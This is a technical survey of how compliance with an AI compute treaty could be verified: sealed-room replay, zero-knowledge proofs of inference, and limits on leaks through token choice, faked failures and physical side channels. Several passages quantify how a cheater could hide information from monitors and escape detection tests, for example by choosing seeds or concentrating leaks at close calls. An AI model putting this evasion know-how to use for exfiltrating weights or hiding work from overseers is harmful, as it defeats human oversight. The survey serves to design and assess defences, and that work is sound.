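*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes sending all of a computer's traffic through an interlock, a device that belongs to the Verifier and records commitments to the traffic while it is still encrypted. The Verifier occasionally picks an output at random, and the Prover must then show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well.

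Information theory measures in bits how well the permitted computation explains a recorded token. If the computation assigns the token a probability *q*, then −log₂ *q* bits remain unexplained. A token with *q* = 0.99 has about 0.015 unexplained bits, and one with *q* = 0.5 has one. A token that a cheater picked freely from a vocabulary of 200,000 could carry 17.6 bits. A secret workload can send out its results only in these unexplained bits.

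Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, found that recomputation can cut the information an attacker hides in a model's answers to under 0.5 per cent of what it would otherwise be, making theft at least 200 times slower. But if 0.5 per cent of 17.6 bits per token remained usable, a large cluster producing 200 million tokens a second could still leak 2.2 megabytes a second, enough to steal a one-terabyte model in a little over five days.

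The workshop paper offers three ways to repeat the computation without exposing the Prover's secrets, and each leaves different openings for a cheat:

| Arrangement | How the Prover might cheat | How the Verifier might cheat | What protects each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Prover's machine in an enclosure that the Verifier controls | The machine fetches the answer from outside, or already holds it | Sensors hidden in the walls pick up the machine's radio emissions or power use | The Verifier controls everything that goes in. The Prover inspects the empty enclosure and takes its machine home afterwards |
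| The Verifier's machine in an enclosure that the Prover controls | Its staff tamper with the machine to force a clean verdict | The machine hides secrets in its verdict or its emissions | The Prover controls everything that comes out. The Verifier's inspectors watch over the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof, with no enclosure | It exploits a flaw in the proof system | It studies whatever the proof leaves public | Both sides examine the mathematics and write their own checking software |

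Cankaya's auditing environment is a version of the second arrangement that adds machines to compare results. The other two arrangements keep readable records off the Verifier's hardware entirely. The architecture has a plan for a prototype but no test results yet.

### What a closed box can show

Suppose the Verifier's guards put the Prover's computer in a shielded room with one cable in and one cable out. The Verifier sends in an encrypted question whose hash it has held since March. The computer decrypts the question, runs the model, encrypts the answer with the original key and sends it out. If the hash of that answer matches the answer hash recorded in March, the computer has reproduced the record, and the Verifier's equipment has handled only encrypted data. Both hashes have to be reliable, and the taps that Cankaya and colleagues designed could supply them without a jointly trusted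 processor.

The Verifier should draw the record only after sealing the room, so that nobody can load its answer beforehand. Loading every answer is hardly possible, because a year's answers from the 100,000-chip cluster would fill about 19 petabytes even in compact form.

In this arrangement, the Verifier has no computer in the room, so nothing can leak through one. But this also means the Verifier never learns which program ran. The Prover's machine may report that it used an approved model, but the Verifier has no reason to believe the report. The Verifier can rely only on outside measurements of input size, output size, running time and electricity use.

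Such measurements can still put an upper limit on how much computation the machine did. If the room holds eight chips that each perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the answer arrives within a minute, the machine has used at most 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which is about 20 million times as many.

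### Workloads that divide into small pieces

A single answer that needs little computation does not rule out training, because a training run also consists of many small steps. In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a property of the whole workload. They argue that serving a model has this property and that training a leading model cannot have it.

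The Prover first commits to a frozen program *P*, which includes the model's weights. The workload is compartmentalised if the Prover can divide all its traffic into pairs of an input *x* and an output *y* such that, for every pair,

- *P* produces exactly *y* from *x*,
- *x* and *y* are each smaller than an agreed size, and
- the calculation takes no more than an agreed number of operations.

The Verifier samples pairs and has the Prover reproduce them in the closed room. Every replay has to start from the frozen program and *x* alone, with nothing left over from earlier work.

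Serving a model passes easily because a very long conversation of a million tokens takes up only about 2 megabytes, and the frozen weights contain everything else the answer depends on.

The Prover could try to make a training run fit in two ways, and both fail by a wide margin. It could present the whole run as one pair, with the training data as input and the finished model as output. A modest run on a trillion tokens has a million times as much input as the long conversation and needs far more computation. Or the Prover could present each training step as a separate pair. A step can use as little text as a conversation, but its input also includes the current weights and the optimiser's running averages, because these have changed since the Prover froze the program. At 10 to 14 bytes per parameter, they take up at least 10 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model, five million times the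 size of the conversation. Reuter and colleagues claim that even a training algorithm designed to cheat could not pass.

That claim rests on argument, and several doubts remain. The margin of five million holds only if a step has to carry the full training state. Developers often adapt a model by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If the extra weights took up 200 megabytes, they would exceed the limit by a factor of only 100, and a cheater could try to divide them among several inputs. This matters more for giving an approved model a forbidden skill than for building a new model.

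Reinforcement learning is harder to exclude. The model attempts a task many times, and the training software then adjusts the weights to favour the successful attempts. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference and can take most of the computing. A state could therefore produce them openly in its monitored clusters and adjust the weights in a much smaller hidden data centre. Every pair in the monitored clusters would pass. The state would have to load the adjusted weights into those clusters from time to time, so whether this works depends largely on how often the rules let it replace the frozen program.

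The Verifier also cannot see what the frozen program contains. It can check that the same encrypted file enters the room at each audit, but not that the file holds an approved model. An unapproved chatbot would pass the audit, and so would a chatbot that writes fraudulent messages. The method can therefore support a ban on large training runs, but not the wider agreement in the first section, which allows only approved models and uses.

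Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* combines compartments with traffic limits and uses no recomputation. The company would divide a site into small pods, throttle the traffic between each pod and the outside, and route work at random so that the same pods could not cooperate for long. It aims to make a new model at least ten times the size of today's leading ones too expensive to train, but does not claim to make training impossible. The company presents this as a first phase, before taps and replay are ready.

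### A proof in place of a room

A zero-knowledge proof would let the Verifier learn which model ran without seeing the weights. The Prover publishes a commitment to the weights *W* and then proves the statement

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *F* is the published sequence of calculations, *x* the prompt, *r* the random seed and *y* the answer. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

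Checking is quick because it is easier to check a calculation than to do it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, or matrices. In the 1970s the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check such a product without repeating it. Suppose someone claims that

A = (1 2 / 3 4), B = (5 6 / 7 8) and AB = (19 22 / 43 50),

where the slash separates the rows. The checker picks a random pair of numbers, say (1, 2). Multiplying it by B gives (17, 23), and multiplying that by A gives (63, 143). Multiplying (1, 2) by the claimed product also gives (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the claimed product had 51 in place of 50, the last number would have been 145. For matrices with thousands of rows, this takes thousands of times less work than the multiplication. A false product can pass by luck, but if the checker picks from two billion possible numbers,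 the chance is at most one in two billion.

Proof systems for AI extend this idea to matrices that the checker never sees. The Prover commits to the weights and intermediate results before the random numbers are chosen. A protocol called sumcheck then reduces a claim about billions of numbers to a claim about the committed data at one random point. The Prover reveals the value at that point and proves that it matches the commitment. For steps that are not simple sums and products, the Prover shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the Prover mixes in random values so that the values it reveals look random.

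*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is designed to catch a commercial provider that secretly runs a smaller model to save money, while keeping an honest provider's parameters private. A treaty audit also has to keep the conversation private. The Prover would have to prove that it knows a record with the hash the tap sent out, and that the approved model produces the answer from the question in that record.

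The proof therefore has to cover the hash calculation as well. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) measured the main part of the time this adds for BLAKE3, a modern hash function, at 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte block. A 2-megabyte record has about 31,000 blocks, so it would add less than a tenth of a second. A tap that uses SHA-256 would need a separate design.

Whether the customer's request was allowed would need a separate check. The parties could agree on an AI model to inspect conversations, and the Prover could prove that this model had classified the conversation as allowed. Each audit would then need proofs for two models, and a cleverly worded conversation could still cause the inspecting model to misclassify it.

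### Measured costs

The fastest proof system for large models in 2024, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Running the model normally takes under a tenth of a second per token, according to *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024), which calls speed the most significant problem for such proofs.

Two systems from November 2026 are far faster. Solberg proved all 4,096 tokens of a sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, which took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. The AI company Anthropic built the other system, FlashProve, with academic and industrial partners. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip for a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about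 17 billion parameters per token. The overhead was about 72 times the ordinary chip time, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

| System | Model | Measured | Time per 1,000 tokens | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens in 803 s | 392 s | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT (October 2026) | 13 billion | 512 tokens in 130.6 s | 255 s | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s | 23 s | No |
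| FlashProve (November 2026) | 400 billion, about 17 billion per token | 110 tokens a second | 9 s | Yes |

These are the developers' own figures, measured on different chips and with texts of different lengths. They also cover different amounts of work, since *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for instance, separately counts the time to commit to the weights, which is 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. Still, the improvement is too large to come from differences in measurement. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model that FlashProve handles in nine seconds.

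Some other claims are harder to assess. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second but has not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results. It also mentions a 2025 preprint that claims 150 seconds per token on a single processor core but describes no experiment.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal a secret model. At 3,200 checks a day, that would take about six days.

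*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes even less computation but reveals more. The Prover commits to every intermediate number, then opens only those along a few random paths from the answer back to the question. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model's computation. One check can easily miss a small change, so the method relies on many. Each check also discloses the weights along its paths, roughly 1.6 megabytes. If the paths never overlapped, three days at 3,200 checks a day would disclose as much data as the whole model contains. The method therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

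### How much could a Prover afford to prove?

The Verifier can draw a sample of the work after it is done and ask for zero-knowledge proofs of the sample only. Most reports on AI verification say that such proofs take too much computing, which is true if the Prover has to prove everything. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a training run would take 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself.

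Suppose a proof costs a million times as much as the work it covers, and the Prover sets aside 0.1 per cent of its computing for proofs. It can then prove

0.001 / 1,000,000 = 10⁻⁹

of its work, or one token in a billion. The usual reply is that a token depends on everything before it in the conversation. If the proof has to cover 10,000 tokens of context to establish one, the Prover can check only one token in ten trillion.

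A cluster that produces 200 million tokens a second makes about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ a year. The first estimate gives 6.3 million proofs a year and the second gives 630, fewer than two a day. With the sampling formula from the previous section, a year of *n* clean proofs rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, a false share of roughly 3/*n*:

| Assumption | Proofs a year | False tokens that a clean year would rule out | Data they could carry |
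|---|---|---|---|
| Million-fold overhead, one token per proof | 6.3 million | 3 billion | 7 gigabytes |
| Million-fold overhead, 10,000 tokens per proof | 630 | 30 trillion | 66 terabytes |
| Speed of Sable, 16,384 tokens per proof | 7.9 million | 2.4 billion | 5 gigabytes |

The last column assumes that a cheater can choose each false token freely. Seven gigabytes is less than 1% of a one-terabyte model. Sixty-six terabytes is enough for 66 such models, so if the second estimate is right, proofs would do little to stop a theft or a secret workload.

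The second estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because a proof that covers a whole conversation can check every token of the answer, not just the last one. FlashProve's developers tested this and found no measurable difference in speed, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. But a cheater could concentrate the false tokens in a few conversations, so the worst case in the table is unchanged.

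The Prover can also avoid proving the context. While a model writes, it stores numbers called keys and values for each earlier token, and it needs only these to produce the next one. If the Prover publishes hashes of the keys and values as it goes, each proof can start from them and cover a single step. This brings the number of proofs back to 6.3 million a year. But a false step can now store false keys and values, which later steps will process correctly, so the cheater can hide more than one token's worth of data in each false step. If the keys and values for one token take 30 kilobytes, three billion false steps could hold 90 terabytes. This data would still have to leave the cluster as tokens, which would slow the cheater down.

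The objection about context was sound, but measurements from November 2026 show that an overhead of a million is out of date for models that use integer arithmetic. Solberg proved a sequence of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. At that speed, 0.1 per cent of a cluster of 100,000 chips, or 100 chips, would complete 7.9 million such proofs a year. This is better than the optimistic estimate, even though each proof covers the full context, and is nearly seven times as many checks as replay would complete at 3,200 a day.

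The calculation uses the speed of a proof that is not zero-knowledge, for a model much smaller than the leading ones. A model that uses ten times as many parameters per token would allow about a tenth as many proofs. FlashProve does hide the weights, but it handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time.

### Proving the arithmetic that the chips performed

The fast systems all prove integer calculations, but data centres normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic. A proof works with whole numbers in a finite range, where additions give the same result in any order. Floating-point results can change with the order of addition because the sums are rounded.

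Converting a model to integers changes its answers slightly. Solberg found that the integer version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. For FlashProve, the two versions differed at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. Even at the lower rate, a 100-token answer would match throughout less than once in a thousand tries if the differences were independent. Ticong reports that FlashProve's developers compared 192 ordinary replies with the integer model and none matched at every position.

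An honest Prover would therefore fail the audit unless its data centre served the integer model to customers. The loss of quality may be acceptable, since two of Solberg's integer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and school mathematics. But a treaty would have to make developers change the software their whole business runs on, which is a much bigger demand than keeping a log of batch sizes for replay.

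Alternatively, the parties could accept answers close to what the integer model would have produced. FlashProve has an optional rule of this kind. Wherever the rule allows either of two tokens, a cheater can use the choice to send one bit.

The third possibility is to prove the floating-point calculation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) attempts this for models as providers serve them, with random sampling and batching. A proof for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of chip time, and Song has not yet proved that this version reveals nothing beyond the correctness of the calculation.

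*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes a way to verify training, where small rounding differences build up over millions of steps. The developer would hash selected intermediate results throughout the run, and taps would hash the traffic between servers. When an auditor challenged a step, the developer would rerun it on its own chips and prove only that randomly chosen numbers in it, including their rounding, followed from the committed ones. The paper estimates that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, mostly because the chips would have to add numbers in a fixed order.

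They describe this as about five orders of magnitude below Baker and colleagues' estimate, but the two figures measure different things. The 2 to 10 per cent is the overhead on the training run and does not include making the proofs. Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about three years and list thirteen open problems. Their first design also leaves out reinforcement learning and models that activate only part of their parameters for each token, which account for much of current development.

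### Public architectures and faulty proofs

The checker of a proof has to know which calculation the proof is about, so FlashProve and most similar systems keep the weights secret but make the architecture public, including the number and size of the layers and how they connect. Proofs were attractive because a sealed room cannot protect a short trade secret, although it does protect the weights, which would take centuries to leak. A new architecture is such a secret, and a proof of this kind would reveal it, though not the training data or the training method. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the architecture in a private specification and prove statements about it, but nobody has built this part of the design. For now, proofs suit a Prover with valuable weights and an ordinary architecture.

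A proof can also be valid and still establish the wrong thing. Engineers must translate the model into a list of equations that every honest run satisfies. If they leave one out, a dishonest run may satisfy the rest, and the checker will accept it. A typical mistake comes from the finite range of numbers, which wrap around at a limit as a clock does at 12. If the limit is 7, the equation 3 × 4 = 5 is true, because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. A Prover could then claim 5 when the real answer is 12. Solberg's numbers wrap around at about two billion, and sums inside a large model can come within a factor of two of that, so Solberg had to prove limits on the size of every quantity to ensure that no equation could wrap.

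FlashProve's developers used Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to show that their protocol has only a negligible probability of accepting a false statement. They wrote a slow checking program in Lean and a fast one in C++. The two agreed on every test, but the guarantee covers only the slow one. According to Help Net Security, the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system. The slow program may be fast enough for a treaty, which needs far fewer checks than a commercial service. Each side could also write its own checking program.

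Cankaya treats the auditing environment as plan A and zero-knowledge proofs as plan B if they mature. Both can use the same taps, hashes and stored records, so a treaty could begin with auditing in sealed rooms and switch to proofs later. A Prover that corrupts the computers in the room today may then have to give a zero-knowledge proof for the same record years later.

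## What can still leak or stay hidden

Cankaya and colleagues think it is probably futile to try to stop every leak from a monitored data centre, so they estimate how much information each remaining route could carry and consider what a cheater could do with it. If the gateway cleans the packet headers and sends packets on a schedule, the text of the model's answers is by far the largest remaining route.

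### Messages in the choice of words

Approximate replay tolerates small rounding differences, which leaves a cheater some freedom to choose tokens. To measure this freedom, Rinberg and colleagues ran four open models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, capping each answer at 500 tokens. At each position, they counted the tokens that their check would accept. A cheater can send nothing where the check accepts only one token, but a choice between two can carry one bit, and a choice among eight can carry three.

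For the largest model, these bits added up to the figure given in the previous section, less than 0.5 per cent of what a free choice of tokens could carry. Its vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, so a free choice carries about 17 bits. Cankaya and colleagues multiply the two figures to get 0.085 bits per token, which they round up to 0.1. A site with 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could then leak

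200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

That is 5 megabytes a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in 2.3 days. (The estimate of five days in the previous section was for a cluster half the size.)

Nobody has carried out such a theft, and the figure rests on several worst-case assumptions: every chip runs at full speed all day, the cheater controls every answer, an accomplice collects them all, and their code makes perfect use of every token the check would accept. Rinberg and colleagues found that only about 2 per cent of tokens were branching points, where rounding leaves the next token undetermined. If each of these offers two choices, the leak falls to 0.02 bits per token, and the same theft would take 12 days.

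Other assumptions favour the defender. The prompts were ordinary, but an accomplice could search for prompts that produce more branching points. The check also relies on random seeds that the cheater cannot influence. Rinberg and colleagues considered an intruder who has taken over a company's server, so the company could supply the seeds. Under a treaty, the company is the suspect, and a Prover that chose its own seeds could pick ones that happened to produce a useful text. Replay would still confirm every token. The coin-flip protocol could supply the seeds instead, preferably in Blum's one-sided version, so that the Verifier would not know them.

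It is also unclear how often the check flags honest tokens. The abstract gives a false-alarm rate below one in 100, while the main text gives one in 10,000. If auditors checked 3,200 answers a day, each 500 tokens long, they would see up to 16,000 false alarms a day at the higher rate and about 160 at the lower one. At either rate, a single flagged token proves nothing, so auditors have to combine evidence from many answers.

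### Adding up weak evidence

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, designed a test that does this. They first measured how often honest replays disagree. Between 0.4 and 1.75 per cent of tokens differed, depending on the model, and 41 to 87 per cent of answers contained at least one difference. Most differences occurred where two tokens had nearly equal totals. As in DiFR, a difference is more suspicious when the gap between the totals is wide.

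The test keeps a running score. In a simplified example, suppose that 2 per cent of honest answers contain a suspicious difference. The score starts at 1. The monitor multiplies it by 10.8 after each suspicious answer and by 0.8 after every other answer. For an honest cluster, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 10.8 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. If a cheater makes 20 per cent of the answers suspicious, the score typically passes 200 after about 18 answers. The real test averages seven such scores, each for a different size of gap between the leading tokens, and keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 1 per cent.

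The results depended on whether the cheater knew the seed. Without it, a cheater cannot tell which differences will look like close calls. The test caught every simulated leak by cheaters without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, at leak rates of 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. A simple alarm based on Rinberg and colleagues' categories missed all of these leaks and went off on every honest stream.

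A cheater who knows the seed can confine the changes to close calls, and treaty designers have to assume this will happen unless something keeps the seed from the Prover's software. The test still caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token from one 32-billion-parameter model, typically after 85 answers. But within the experiment's limit of 250 answers, it never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token from a mixture-of-experts model of similar size, whose honest replays were noisier. At that rate, the 200,000-chip site could leak a terabyte in under eight days.

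A longer test would not necessarily catch this leak, because the score grows only if suspicious answers are more common than the limit set for honest ones. That limit was based on only 125 honest answers per model, so it had to be loose. More honest answers would tighten it and might expose the leak. Even then, short secrets would remain at risk. At 0.0165 bits per token, another rate that went unnoticed on the same model, a 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 31 answers of 500 tokens.

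### What exact replay would change

If replay reproduces an answer to the last bit, the check can accept only one token at each position, so a cheater has no choice of tokens in any answer that auditors open. A false answer can still go undetected if auditors do not open it.

Take the earlier example of a site that answers 17 billion requests a day, one in a million of them false. At 400 million tokens a second, the average answer has about 2,000 tokens. If the cheater chooses all the tokens in the 17,000 false answers freely, they carry

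17,000 × 2,000 × 17 bits = 578 million bits, or about 72 megabytes a day.

The leak under approximate replay was 432 gigabytes a day, about 6,000 times the current 72 megabytes a day. Moving a terabyte at the current rate would take about 38 years, and daily audits would probably expose a false answer within the first year.

The Prover would still control some of the settings it logs, such as the batch size. Because these settings affect rounding, the Prover could choose them to change the result when two outcomes are nearly tied. Batch-invariant software would prevent this.

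Cankaya and colleagues suggest another remedy for sites where exact replay fails. The cluster would send the active warden the scores of the 50 or so most likely tokens, and the warden would add a little noise and choose the token itself. If the noise is larger than the rounding differences, it mostly drowns out any message hidden in them. The exchange would add microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds. It would also add about 400 kilobytes of traffic a second per chip, or 80 gigabytes a second for the whole site, which is as much as the answers take up in their wasteful templates. Nobody has tested whether the answers would get worse.

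### Failures that carry a message

A cluster can also leak information through server failures. If a server fails partway through an answer, the accomplice sees where the text stopped. An answer of up to 8,000 tokens can stop in about 8,000 places, so the stopping point can carry about 13 bits (log₂ 8,000).

The earlier estimate of 96 hardware failures a day at a site with 200,000 chips comes from Meta, which counted 419 interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 chips. If every one of the 96 were fake, they would carry

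96 × 13 = 1,248 bits a day.

A terabyte would take over 17 million years to leak this way, but a 256-bit key would take about five hours.

The estimate assumes a fully loaded site, which makes it high, but it counts only the information carried by where an answer stops. A cheater may also be able to choose which answer to interrupt. With 8 million answers in progress at once, that choice could carry another 23 bits and nearly triple the total. The failure rate is also uncertain because it comes from chips used for training, and Cankaya and colleagues found no comparable figures for chips that serve models.

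Auditors can search the hashed records for a site that fails too often. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest that the warden could cause fake failures that an outsider could not tell from real ones. The accomplice would then have to work out which failures carried the message. Even a thousand fake failures a day would affect only one in 17 million requests.

### Leaks through the building

All these estimates assume that information leaves only through the tapped fibres. But electronics also give off radio waves, heat and sound, and draw varying amounts of power. A cheater can use any of these to send a signal. The most detailed treatment for AI data centres is MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), which surveys published experiments and proposes defences.

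The survey starts from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which any channel can carry information:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

*C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* the bandwidth in hertz, *S* the signal power and *N* the noise power. With a bandwidth of 10,000 hertz and a signal as strong as the noise, the limit is 10,000 bits per second. It falls to about 14 bits per second if the signal is a thousandth as strong as the noise. A defender can therefore lower this limit by weakening the signal, adding noise or narrowing the band.

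| Route | Rates that MIRI lists | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips | 300 kbit/s at close range, 100 kbit/s through 15 cm of concrete | Metal enclosure and radio jamming |
| Ultrasound through air | 800 kbit/s over 0.7 m | Metal enclosure and a search for transmitters |
| Ultrasound through metal | 17 Mbit/s through 6 cm of steel | Air gaps between racks, and mounts that absorb vibration |
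| Power cables | 1 kbit/s by varying a processor's load, several Mbit/s with a hidden modem | Electrical filters and added noise |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kbit/s (a calculation) | Water that falls through air into an earthed tank |
| Magnetic fields through metal | Up to 100 bit/s | None, because the rate is so low |

Most of the fastest routes need hardware that a server doesn't, such as an ultrasonic transmitter, which inspectors can look for. But software can make memory chips emit a radio signal without extra hardware, by changing how the memory runs. MIRI would therefore address radio signals and power cables first if time were short.

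The proposal puts a metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, with a jammer inside. The Verifier controls the jammer, so its sensors can subtract the known noise and detect any remaining signal, while the cheater's accomplice receives only noise. Ordinary radios have already used this method to remove all but about one part in 8,000 of their own noise. The jammer can also switch off at unpredictable moments while the sensors keep monitoring. Limiting the cheater to a kilobit per second over a one-gigahertz band requires keeping the cheater's signal below a millionth of the noise.

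MIRI aims to limit leaks to a few kilobits a second rather than stop them entirely, because this makes the defences much cheaper. At 5 kilobits a second, a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each would take over three years to leak. Parts would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. Much of the uncertainty comes from the power filters, because manufacturers mostly make them to order.

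If each rack holds 72 chips, shielding a site with 200,000 chips would take about 350 enclosures and cost $12 million to $52 million. That estimate leaves out guards and inspections. At MIRI's price of $4 million a rack, taking ten racks apart to look for hidden devices could destroy $40 million worth of hardware, which could be as much as all the shielding costs.

With that many enclosures, the limit that protects the weights has to hold for the building as a whole. If each enclosure leaked 5 kilobits a second and an accomplice could collect all the signals, the site would leak about 1.7 megabits a second. The 70-billion-parameter model would then leak in about four days instead of three years. MIRI treats the whole data centre as the outermost perimeter, but its cost estimate covers the groups of racks.

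Even the smaller target may be hard to meet, because power cables can carry hidden signals. Commercial filters let through the lowest few thousand hertz, since blocking them would also waste power. MIRI calculates that a strong signal in this range could carry 67 kilobits a second per cable, or 4.3 megabits a second across the 64 cables that feed eight racks. Added noise should reduce this to tens of bits a second per cable, but at 20 bits a second each, 64 cables would still carry more than a kilobit a second in total.

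Published experiments show that the channels exist, and manufacturers already test filters and enclosures against military standards, but nobody has built the complete arrangement or let an expert team attack it. The survey is based on three weeks of research, and MIRI says the parties would probably want a prototype before relying on the arrangement.

### A stricter limit for the auditing room

A leak of a few kilobits a second would be far too much for the auditing environment, where the secrets at risk can be as short as the page of notes described in the previous section. In the main data centre, the shielding stops the Prover from getting the results of secret work out of its own machines, and the most important results there, such as a trained model, are large.

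At 5 kilobits a second, that page would leak in about three seconds. Making it take a year would require a limit of one bit every 33 minutes, which is ten million times stricter. No sensor can confirm that a room leaks so little, so the parties cannot rely on limiting the leak rate here.

Because the room is small, the parties can rely more on other precautions. They could shield three racks heavily, which would be too expensive for a whole data centre. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. The machines could run on batteries during an audit, with no power cable leaving the room. They would hold only the records under audit, which the parties could erase afterwards. The Verifier should never take its computer back, because anything the computer has read might still be in its memory. These precautions are suggestions based on the threat, and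 nobody has yet designed the room in detail.

### What an edge tap does not see

Cankaya and colleagues place no limit on hidden messages that enter the data centre. Customers may send any text, images, code or encrypted files, and any of these can contain instructions for a secret job. The gateway records these messages, but an auditor who opens the record may see only an ordinary question. A warden could reword prompts while keeping their meaning. This would destroy many hidden codes, but it might also damage a customer's program or a carefully phrased question. Cankaya and colleagues leave this to future research.

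Edge taps also miss secret work whose results stay inside. A Prover could train a forbidden model and keep it on the machines until the treaty collapsed, then expel the inspectors and use it.

Other work produces results that take very little data to report. Suppose a laboratory secretly tests a thousand ways of training a model to learn which works best, which might take thousands of chips several weeks. The answer is a number between 1 and 1,000, which fits in ten bits, and the laboratory could send it out by faking a single hardware failure.

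To detect either kind of work, the Verifier needs evidence of what the chips were doing all day. Taps between servers provide some, and replay can show whether the declared jobs account for the chips' time. Cankaya adds a check of what is in the machines' memory.

### Filling the memory with random numbers

The Verifier can send a machine enough random numbers to fill its entire memory, and later ask for them back. Random numbers cannot be compressed, so a machine that returns them all must have overwritten everything else in its memory, including any secret model. The Verifier does not have to trust the machine, because it checks only the numbers that come back.

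The British company Amodo Design is working on such memory wipes. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey calls the method a proof of secure erasure and wants wipes to take minutes rather than hours or days. In practice, a small amount of memory may be impossible to wipe.

Sending the random numbers is slow because an Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so a site with 200,000 of them would need 16 petabytes. The Verifier could instead send each machine a short seed and have it calculate the numbers with a deliberately slow function. A machine rigged to cheat could delete the numbers and recalculate them when asked, so the Verifier has to time the answers.

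Suppose the Verifier asks a question that depends on every number in the memory. The chip reads its memory at about 3,000 gigabytes a second, so an honest machine needs about 27 milliseconds to read all of it. A cheater might move a tenth of the numbers, 8 gigabytes, to a disk to make room for something else. Reading them back at 10 gigabytes a second takes 800 milliseconds, which reveals the cheating. But if the cheater moves only a thousandth of the numbers, the delay is 8 milliseconds, which might pass as ordinary variation.

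A neighbouring chip is a better hiding place for data than a disk. Chips in the same server can exchange about 450 gigabytes a second, so fetching the 8 gigabytes would take only 18 milliseconds. The Verifier therefore has to challenge all connected chips at once, so that none has room to hold another's data. The whole site has to stop for this unless each group of a few hundred chips has its own perimeter, which lets the Prover wipe one group at a time while the others continue to serve customers.

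Disks are the slowest part to wipe. A 28-terabyte disk that writes 250 megabytes a second takes 31 hours to overwrite. To wipe a group in minutes, the parties would have to keep large disks outside its perimeter, behind a tap, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody had hidden one inside. MIRI mentions undeclared drives as a way to evade scheduled wipes.

The same kind of challenge can run while the chips are at work. The Prover loads the approved model, and random numbers fill the remaining memory. As long as the machine keeps answering questions about those numbers on time, a second large model cannot fit beside the first. However, customers' conversations also need a constantly changing amount of memory, so some space has to stay free. The challenges also take up some of the chips' time.

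The Verifier cannot use memory challenges to check what the approved model is doing, because misusing it takes no extra memory. In theory, the Verifier could use program obfuscation to scramble the permitted program so that it can be run but not understood or altered, but the known methods are far too slow for an AI model. Software checks of this kind are therefore most convincing for a machine that is supposed to be idle, and in that case switching off the power and checking the electricity meter is simpler.

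### How much hidden work would matter

Cankaya leaves open whether a cheater would need one secret training run or several to defeat a slowdown, and how large the runs would have to be. The same questions are open for reinforcement learning and for using existing models. Some rough estimates are possible.

Suppose the declared jobs explain 95 per cent of the chips' time at a site with 200,000 chips. The missing 5 per cent is equivalent to 10,000 chips. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, a month of hidden work amounts to

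10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

That is the threshold at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. A 5 per cent error in the accounts is therefore too large for a treaty that bans training at this scale. With a 1 per cent error, the same run would take five months.

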